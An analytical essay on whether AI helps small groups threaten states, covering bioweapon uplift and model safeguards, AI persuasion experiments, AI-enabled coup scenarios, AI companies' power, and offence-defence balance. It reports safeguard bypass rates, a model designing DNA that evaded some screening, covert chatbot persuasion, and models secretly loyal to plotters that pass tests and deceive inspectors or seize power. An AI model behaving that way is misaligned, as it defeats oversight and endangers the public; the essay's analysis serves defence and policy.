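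People with scientific training may also be a greater concern than novices. Aum's weapon makers had such training, and trained people can ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users who already knew more. The published trials have used novices, but a laboratory trial with trained biologists would be closer to Aum's case.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The users included state-backed research groups (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). These cases don't show that small groups have stayed away from AI, because Anthropic can see only its own users, and a cautious group could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

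### What could stop an attack

Governments and companies can try to keep a group from getting help or materials, or to limit the damage if it succeeds. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes analysts' proposal for nine layers of defence. They think cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly would not stop a state, which others must deter instead. A proxy group falls between the two because a state could give it the information and materials that the controls keep from others.

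**Model safeguards.** Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that passed questions on some sensitive subjects to a weaker model. These took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but they also caught harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Biomedical researchers can now apply for wider access.

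Not all such filters work well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants had little trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether. The best of these models generally trail the leaders by only months, and if the same is true in biology, a filter on the strongest model delays misuse by only months. Anthropic also thinks that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of stealing Mythos 5.

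**Screening of DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This could stop a group that has good instructions but lacks the material, unless the group can order from a supplier that screens less carefully. There are gaps both in screening and in US federal rules for risky research, according to the physician Céline Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*. In Anthropic's June tests, Mythos 5 could design DNA that evaded some screening methods for two of ten pathogens, though not reliably. Screening software therefore has to improve along with the models.

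Governments stockpile vaccines against a few known threats, such as smallpox and anthrax, but a new or altered pathogen would require a new vaccine. Regulators first authorised COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. That would save many lives, but an outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time, so governments would still need to detect it early and slow its spread by other means.

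## Could a small group use AI to weaken or take over a state from within?

AI makes propaganda cheaper, and a chatbot can change people's minds in a single conversation, but the best field experiment so far found that hidden persuasion changes few minds in ordinary use. No one is known to have used AI to seize a government, and the most detailed account of how it might happen depends on machines that can replace soldiers and officials. AI companies are the small groups with the most power that could be misused. They already have models that no government built and the public cannot use, though the states where these companies operate have strong powers over them.

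### Does AI win converts or spread distrust?

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects AI influence campaigns to lead to "mass subversion", the spread of distrust, which could hamper even a government's efforts to deal with the dangers of AI. He thinks it "fanciful" that AI could get most of a population to believe whatever its owner wanted.

Propagandists can make people distrustful more easily than they can persuade them of one story, which has to be more convincing than its rivals. To create distrust, they can spread several contradictory stories, and nobody has to believe any of them. But people who trust no one will not follow the propagandists either, so distrust is better suited to weakening a state than to taking it over.

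Most experiments have tested whether AI can change people's opinions. The largest set, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

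The researchers also made a small open-weight model more persuasive. It wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could copy the method, although the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

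Telling people that AI wrote a message doesn't solve the problem, according to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, while changes of opinion came mainly from people who did not. Someone who wanted to divide a country could therefore use AI to mobilize existing supporters on both sides without changing anyone's mind. However, signing a petition takes little effort and carries little risk, so the result may not carry over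 to strikes or violence.

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

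Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to a shift in support of about 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion and about 21 from the open conversation.

The hidden campaign had so little effect partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. Among people who did see the arguments, the estimated effect was still just 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument.

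On average, people who used the altered chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, though they did not trust it less. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would be easier to catch. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about topics such as baseball, which quickly drew public attention.

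The persuader in the experiment controlled a chatbot that people already used, which very few small groups do. If half of a country's voters used such a chatbot and it persuaded 1 per cent of them to support one side, that side would gain half a percentage point of the vote, enough to change the result only in a very close election. Even that may be too high, because the 1-point estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero and few people have firm views on basic income. But the effect could also be larger, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train its model to be more persuasive.

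### What have real campaigns achieved?

Propagandists can also use AI to write material aimed at people who never discuss politics with a chatbot. Around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The operation reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but researchers still disagree about its effect. AI can now do much of the writing, so a far smaller group could produce as much.

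Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a propaganda website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from elsewhere almost word for word. Then its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant. The researchers examined 22,889 articles and found that daily output rose about 2.4-fold after the switch, though they could not rule out that other changes at the site contributed to the increase in output. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones.

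Most of these articles probably served to make the site look genuine. The site succeeded with more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One accused Ukraine's president of buying luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. AI made it easier to pass such stories off as real news, but the campaign still needed a story that people wanted to share.

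*Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* (Murero, 2026) reviewed the first three years of research since generative AI tools became widely available. The evidence that propagandists use AI to write material and partly automate its spread is fairly strong. There is much less evidence that AI runs whole campaigns by itself, or about how these campaigns affect society. Murero warns that covert effects that build up slowly are hard to measure, so the lack of evidence does not show that they are small.

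Fearon's doubts about mass conversion therefore have good support, but his fear of mass distrust remains largely untested. The experimenters measured opinions and petition signatures, which reveal little about whether people still trust officials or will cooperate with one another. Fearon also thinks distrust was growing without much help from AI, so AI's contribution would be hard to measure.

### How could AI make a coup easier?

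A group that spreads distrust still needs people who will obey it if it wants to govern. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how AI might remove that need. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, all of whom can refuse.

Such refusals have defeated coups that began with great advantages. The plotters who tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. Their attempt collapsed within three days, after troops failed to storm the Russian parliament building. Rebel troops captured Berlin in 1920, but a general strike and uncooperative civil servants helped force their leader, Wolfgang Kapp, out within days.

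Davidson and colleagues consider several ways a few people could gain power if AI became better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion, and could also control robots that replaced soldiers and manual workers. They think companies might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of such systems by 2030.

**Systems loyal to a leader.** Suppose an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival is doing the same. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Their makers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which should come first when they conflict. If he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out, even if he wasn't planning a coup when the army bought them.

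**Hidden loyalties.** The head of an AI company might replace most of the staff with obedient AI, then order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build later ones and pass the loyalty on, until one of them controlled military equipment. Each model could behave well in tests and reveal its loyalty only when the coup began. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide a goal in this way.

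A few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to design weapons or hack into the army's robots without involving human engineers who might report them. They might not need to control the whole army, because some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

These dangers can reinforce one another. For example, a company head with exclusive access to the best hacking AI could use it to hide loyalties from inspectors. A ruler who took power with the help of human allies could later replace them with AI, and strikes would lose their force if machines did the strikers' jobs.

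### How much force and consent would a coup still need?

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such a coup would require AI far beyond what existed then. AI's hacking ability has advanced quickly since, as the AISI tests showed, but there is no robot army for plotters to take over. The scenarios that rely on loyal machines also work only if governments have handed soldiers' and officials' work to AI, and governments can limit how much they hand over.

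The battalion comparison is weaker than it looks. A small force can win if the rest of the army stays in its barracks, often because officers expect the coup to succeed or do not want to fight their colleagues. A few thousand robots might not keep the army there, since officers could be more willing to fire on machines. Plotters would need enough force to defeat the remaining troops or a way to persuade them to stand aside.

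Fearon argues more broadly that intelligence alone is not enough. An AI might have a brilliant plan for a swarm of drones, but turning it into a working force takes factories and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and know things the planner does not. He was writing about new weapons, but running a country after a coup poses the same problem on a larger scale. If human workers still ran the ports and power stations, the new ruler would need many of them to keep working.

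Davidson and colleagues could answer that AI would eventually do those jobs too. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of the army and the economy could run without people at the time of the coup. Fearon's objection is strong while people still do most of the work, but it weakens as machines replace them.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI. They would struggle to check whether it would help with a coup without revealing the plan, and a system trained to deceive inspectors might also deceive its owner. Davidson and colleagues accept that an AI with its own hidden goals might help with a coup and later seize power for itself. This risk should deter careful plotters but may not deter reckless ones.

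These obstacles matter least to a leader who is already in office. A president has lawful authority and officials who are used to obeying. Even without robot soldiers, AI that only the president controlled could help watch opponents, censor critics and spread propaganda. The president could then remove limits on presidential power one at a time, perhaps without any single step provoking the mass refusal that defeated Kapp.

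### What would make an AI coup harder?

Forethought recommends that AI developers forbid their systems from helping with coups and have independent groups test whether the systems obey. It also wants auditors to look for hidden loyalties in the models, the training data and the code, and security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with a model.

The central proposal for governments is that no one person should command enough military AI to carry out a coup. Armies should also buy their AI systems from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's products would not affect the whole force. Davidson and colleagues would avoid merging national AI development into a single project unless this was needed to reduce other risks.

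They also want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent bodies. This would make it harder for one group to gain exclusive access, but each additional user would add a risk of misuse or theft. Giving access only to courts, legislatures and approved outside experts would be less risky than releasing the model to everyone.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a determined leader could abolish many of these protections. But they argue that a leader could not single-handedly remove some of them, such as government oversight of AI projects. Others would be harder to remove if developers and governments had put them in place efficiently and argued for them convincingly. They also think some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so adopting protections early might prevent them from being tempted.

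Hidden loyalties in an AI model would probably be harder to find than hidden propaganda. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly. A model secretly loyal to coup plotters might give no unusual answers until it was too late to stop them.

### Are AI companies rivals of the state or its servants?

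On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This cryptography keeps messages private and helps computers confirm who they are communicating with, and governments would normally prize the discovery of such weaknesses. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

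They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also moved up their own systems' switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had already called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Conflicting messages that week alarmed investors, and the price of bitcoin plunged. According to the public account, the NSA had learned of the weaknesses in encryption from private firms. Outsiders cannot be sure of this, because the NSA would have had good reason to keep quiet if it already knew.

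A company that kept such a discovery secret might be able to spy on others or sell the method. How much it could do would depend on how practical the attacks were, which the companies did not disclose. It would also have to act before anyone else found the same weakness. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that such a secret may not last long. Using the discovery as a threat would be difficult, because a government that learned of the weakness could start replacing the affected systems.

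The companies have sometimes published their methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed system for digital signatures and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In December, when the weaknesses were in cryptography that people relied on, the companies kept the details private. The government was able to take part in that decision only because the companies had come forward.

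The companies' lead may extend well beyond cryptography. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said both companies had models far more powerful than those they had released. The companies had struggled to control these models in tests, and their staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. This would keep dangerous abilities from outsiders but also create the exclusive access that worries Forethought. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

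Companies also decide which outsiders may use their most dangerous tools. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first limit its Astra model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. Such a policy can protect the public, but it lets a private company decide whom to trust.

For now, a company's employees can limit what its leaders do. The people who spoke to Mills revealed an internal dispute that executives might have preferred to keep private, and engineers asked to help with a coup could likewise reveal the plan. This protection would weaken if AI replaced most of the engineers.

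States also have powers that no AI company can match, because a company's staff, money and data centres are all within reach of the law. Data centres are too large to hide and need a great deal of electricity. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first, and Congress could pass laws restricting how companies train or use AI.

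A company with its own army can take over a state. The English East India Company gained control of Bengal after a battle in 1757 and later ruled much of India with its own troops. Yet it remained subject to the British Parliament, which gradually tightened control over the company and took away its power to govern in 1858. AI companies have no troops, so they would have to hack, buy or build an armed force before they could take over a state in the same way.

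So far, the US government has relied heavily on the companies' cooperation. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House agreement on AI safety. President Trump called it "morally binding", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The agreement provides for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering whether to give it legal force.

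Close cooperation between an AI company and the government makes the company less likely to turn against the state, but it could help a faction inside the government. A president commands the army but may need a company's models to get loyal AI, and the company has no lawful right to use force itself. Together they could have most of what Forethought's coup scenarios require. Forethought therefore wants legislatures, as well as the executive, to have enough technical expertise to oversee the leading AI projects.

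## Does AI help the challengers more than it helps states?

AI probably does more to help small groups cause harm than to help states prevent it, at least until defenders catch up. It does less to help small groups coerce a government, and whoever already runs a country still has the advantage in holding it. Small groups get strong models within about a year, so a lot depends on what defenders can do in that time. They can do a great deal to protect software, but a year may be too short to build a defence against biological threats.

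### How quickly strong AI spreads

The best open-weight models trail the leading private ones by months, but many are too large to run on a home computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

People who rent AI also pay less each year for the same performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

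Suppose a project needs AI work that costs $10 million today. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the same work will cost about $770,000 after one year and $59,000 after two. Most criminal gangs could afford $59,000 but not $10 million.

The rate varies widely. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. At the slower rate, the $10 million project would still cost about $450,000 after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

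Building a strong model costs far more than using one, though less than outsiders had thought. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

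A final training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (round figures for a chip widely used since 2023). The developer must also pay for researchers and failed experiments. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

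Small groups will therefore get strong AI by downloading, renting or stealing it. Cheaper training matters to them indirectly, because more companies and governments can afford to build a strong model, and any of them might release it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. If strong AI spreads widely, a state would also gain less from sabotaging a rival's laboratory.

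### Why attacks do not get cheaper at the same rate

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and benchmarks are a worse proxy for what an attack costs. A benchmark question is short and has a known answer, while an attacker has to try things that fail, check the results and pay for whatever AI cannot supply, such as accomplices, equipment or a way to launder a ransom.

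Suppose an attack costs $10 million, and half of that pays for work that AI can do. If the price of AI falls 13-fold each year, or 169-fold over two years, that half will then cost about $30,000, but the whole attack will still cost just over $5 million. If AI could do the work that makes up 99 per cent of the original cost, the attack would instead cost about $160,000. The share of the work that AI can do may therefore matter more than the price of AI.

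A benchmark also stays the same from year to year while defended networks change, so an attacker who can cheaply match the best AI of two years ago may face defenders using today's best. The cost of attacking an unchanging target can still fall quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network for about 60 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra, which was released about two months earlier.

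### More effort on both sides can help the attacker first

If AI lets attackers and defenders both do more, the effects need not cancel out. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of invasions and cyberattacks to show that growth in investment by both sides favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high.

If a defender has too few troops to cover a long border, an invader can get through the gaps. When both armies grow, the invader can at first send more troops through the remaining gaps. The gaps disappear once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border.

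Software also has gaps, which are flaws that nobody has found. Suppose a program has ten flaws, an attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If each side has a chance q of finding any given flaw, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10. This simplifies Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, with numbers chosen for illustration.

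| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At the top of the table, the attacker usually finds no flaws. In the middle, each side finds flaws that the other has missed, which is enough for the attacker. At the bottom, the defender has fixed almost everything. AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws moves them down the table, so the attacker's chance of success can rise sharply before it falls.

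In practice, either side could have the advantage. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first. Developers can search a program before releasing it, but they keep adding code, which brings new flaws, and many users install fixes late or never.

### Where software is on the curve

Defenders are finding far more flaws than before. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws that major organisations disclosed in June 2026, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos. Each disclosure lets users fix a flaw, but attackers also learn where to look on unpatched machines.

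Attacks have increased too. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 177 reported attacks from January to mid-November 2026 in which attackers used or probably used AI, up from 80 in all of 2025. In 79 of the 2026 cases, the AI reportedly carried out some of the attack itself, up from 13 the year before. The database counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

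Polls reported in Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The NCSC dates the recent surge in attacks from September, so the polls came too early to capture most of it. A survey of individuals might also miss most attacks on companies and governments.

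Defenders could avoid the dangerous middle of the table by proving that a program has no flaws of a given kind, which is called formal verification. This used to take experts years, so few projects attempted it. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

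The researchers began with existing tests that feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Such a test can try only some of the possible inputs. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement that no input below a certain size would cause a crash, then proved the statement in a form a computer could check. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and in the process Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

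The guarantees are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of computer. They don't protect against a stolen password or an employee who opens a deceptive email. People also have to adopt the verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists slow adoption among the main obstacles, along with cost and a lack of tools for old programming languages such as COBOL.

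Until such proofs cover more software, defenders may do better to focus on repairing damage quickly. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a defender chooses its protections and an attacker then decides how hard to try. When attacks were very cheap, the defender did best by spending all its extra money on faster response and none on finding more flaws. Compared with a defender who could spend only on finding flaws, this cut the expected time under the attacker's control by about 60 per cent and total costs by about 38 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning fits a situation where a failed attempt costs the attacker a few hundred dollars.

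### Why biology is harder to defend

A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. A new vaccine takes longer even after it has been designed, because it needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Even meeting the 100-day goal for vaccines would be slow compared with fixing software. The defender in the table fixes every flaw as soon as it finds it, but in biology an attacker could strike long after defenders had identified a weakness and before they could fix it.

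The number of possible weaknesses may also be very large. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) warn in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins might struggle to find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. If so, a government with better AI than the attacker could still be unable to protect its people, and more investment on both sides would favour the attacker for much longer than in software.

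Some defences avoid this race because they do not depend on knowing the pathogen. Good ventilation, air filters and stockpiled masks protect people from many airborne diseases, including new ones. Providing them widely is expensive, but governments can do it in advance, and an attacker with AI cannot easily make them useless.

### When one success is enough

Defenders have to stop every attempt at a catastrophe, because a single success by any attacker is enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds on this asymmetry in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019), which proposes that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless humanity changed how it governs itself. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, and nobody knows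 whether the urn contains one.

Bostrom defines the present way of governing by three features: limited ability to prevent crimes before they happen, limited ability to solve global problems together, and people with very varied motives. In such a world, a few people will want mass destruction. One of his hypothetical examples is a technology that would let anyone make a nuclear explosion from common materials. Another is a technology that would reward whichever state struck first.

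If each of N small groups has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 1,000 groups and a 0.1 per cent chance each, this comes to 63 per cent. A catastrophe would then be likely within a couple of years, even though a government might consider each group harmless.

The result depends heavily on p, which is a guess. If p is 0.01 per cent, the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls to about 10 per cent, and if p is 1 per cent, a catastrophe is almost certain. No small group is known to have started a deadly epidemic in the thirty years since Aum Shinrikyo's attacks. If the yearly risk had been 63 per cent, the chance of going thirty years without one would have been about one in ten trillion, and at 10 per cent it would still have been only about 4 per cent. So the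 risk was probably below 10 per cent a year, and with 1,000 groups p was probably below 0.01 per cent.

To produce the 63 per cent figure, AI would therefore have to make each group at least ten times as likely to succeed. A tenfold benefit at a single task is very unlikely for novices using models from mid-2025, judging by the largest laboratory trial. But modest gains can multiply across the stages of an attack. If AI made success 1.6 times as likely at each of five stages, the whole attack would become about ten times as likely to succeed. AI would have to help at every stage, including manufacture and delivery, which trials have not tested.

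The assumption that groups succeed or fail independently matters as much as the guess. Groups that use the same models face the same technical obstacles, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that such an attack remains impossible and a 10 per cent chance that AI has made it feasible, giving each group a 1 per cent chance of success. The average chance per group is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one success this year falls from 63 per cent to 10 per cent. But if AI has made the attack feasible, the world could expect about ten successful attacks in a year.

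Real groups also differ in capability. If ten capable groups each had a 10 per cent chance and the other 990 had none, the chance of at least one success would be 65 per cent, nearly the same as before. But the police would have an easier task, because they could watch ten groups closely. AI makes this harder if it turns many of the other 990 into capable groups.

Bostrom thinks that a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing and stronger global governance. A reader of the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom's case for mass surveillance is narrower than critics suggest, because its strength depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. Another reader, in the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, argues that some inventions make later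 ones less dangerous, just as a century of medical progress has made pandemics less dangerous. On this view, the order of inventions matters, so a government could reduce the danger by paying for air filters before dangerous knowledge spreads.

### What AI gives the state

States and the companies under their jurisdiction have far more computing power than any small group. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million AI agents based on frontier models at once, or almost 2 billion cheaper ones (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Governments can find the large data centres that will hold most of these chips, but their control of chips is imperfect. Stewart also describes trade records consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

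Pilz and colleagues argue that the developers with the most computing power usually discover a new capability first. If small groups get the same capability a year later, defenders have that year to prepare. Banks and large technology companies can use that time well because they can afford the best security and have staff to install it.

Town councils and small hospitals often cannot defend themselves well against cyberattacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the world's computers have more weaknesses than attackers have had the capacity to exploit. Many organisations with poor security may therefore have been safe only because no attacker had time for them. AI gives attackers that time. The state depends on thousands of such organisations, so the strength of its best-defended agencies is a poor measure of how much harm an attacker could do.

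**Surveillance and policing.** Secret police used to need enormous staffs. East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 employees, and many more informants, to watch 16 million people. AI can read messages, follow payments and search camera footage with far fewer people. But rare plotters are hard to pick out of a large population. Suppose a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of people, and a country of 100 million contains 1,000 plotters. The system would flag 990 of the plotters along with about a million innocent people. Cheap AI investigators could look into each case, but this would greatly reduce privacy.

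AI may also remove some of the signs that police rely on. In a conspiracy of twenty people, any member might talk, make a mistake or turn out to be an informer. If AI does the work of eighteen of them, the remaining two are much harder to catch.

Governments can require AI companies to test models, keep records and report suspicious users. Lawmakers have often used the amount of computing in training to decide which models such laws cover. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models, and the company now recommends 10^25. A lower threshold would cover more developers, but governments cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

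### How states coped with explosives and drones

States have survived the spread of dangerous technology before. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and revolutionaries soon took up the new explosives. Bombers killed Tsar Alexander II of Russia in 1881, and Irish republicans bombed London in the same decade. Britain responded with tighter laws on explosives and a new police branch to hunt the bombers. Neither the Russian nor the British state fell to these bombers, but bombs remained deadly. In 1995, an American extremist with very little help killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made largely from fertiliser.

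Explosives have coerced governments that had little at stake. In 1983, a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American service personnel, and the United States withdrew its marines from Lebanon within months. The United States could tolerate the consequences of leaving Lebanon, but no government can withdraw from its own capital.

Drones spread quickly to both small groups and states. Islamic State used cheap commercial drones to drop grenades on Iraqi troops in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, before the Iraqi army had much protection against them, but the army still retook the city. States then adopted small drones on a scale no small group could match. Ukraine made more than a million in 2024.

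The fall of Syria's government that December complicates this reassuring pattern. Armed drones, among other weapons, helped rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham reach Damascus in eleven days. But the group already resembled a small state, with thousands of trained fighters and years of experience governing a province, and much of the Syrian army was no longer loyal to the government and would not fight.

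The comparison between dynamite and AI is weakest on speed and scale. Britain had years to adapt to dynamite, whereas AI capabilities can reach a home computer within a year. A bomb damages only what is near it, while a contagious disease spreads and a software flaw may exist in millions of machines.

### Harm, coercion and takeover

Whether AI helps challengers more than states depends on what the challenger wants. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) notes that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean many things, including the incentive to attack, the extent of damage and the power to coerce. Lohn doubts that a single verdict on which side the balance favours is very useful.

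AI helps small groups cause harm more than it helps states prevent it, because small groups can choose the weakest target and need no permission to adopt a new tool. In software, this advantage should shrink against organisations that search for flaws and fix them quickly, but it may last for years against others. In biology, fewer groups can exploit it today, but if more learn to, defenders will take longer to catch up.

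In coercion, small groups and states are more evenly matched. AI could let a group repeat its attacks, which would make its threat to continue more believable. But a group that makes demands has to communicate, wait and often collect money, and each of these gives investigators using AI a chance to trace it. Small groups will probably gain most against companies and local authorities, and against governments with little at stake in the dispute.

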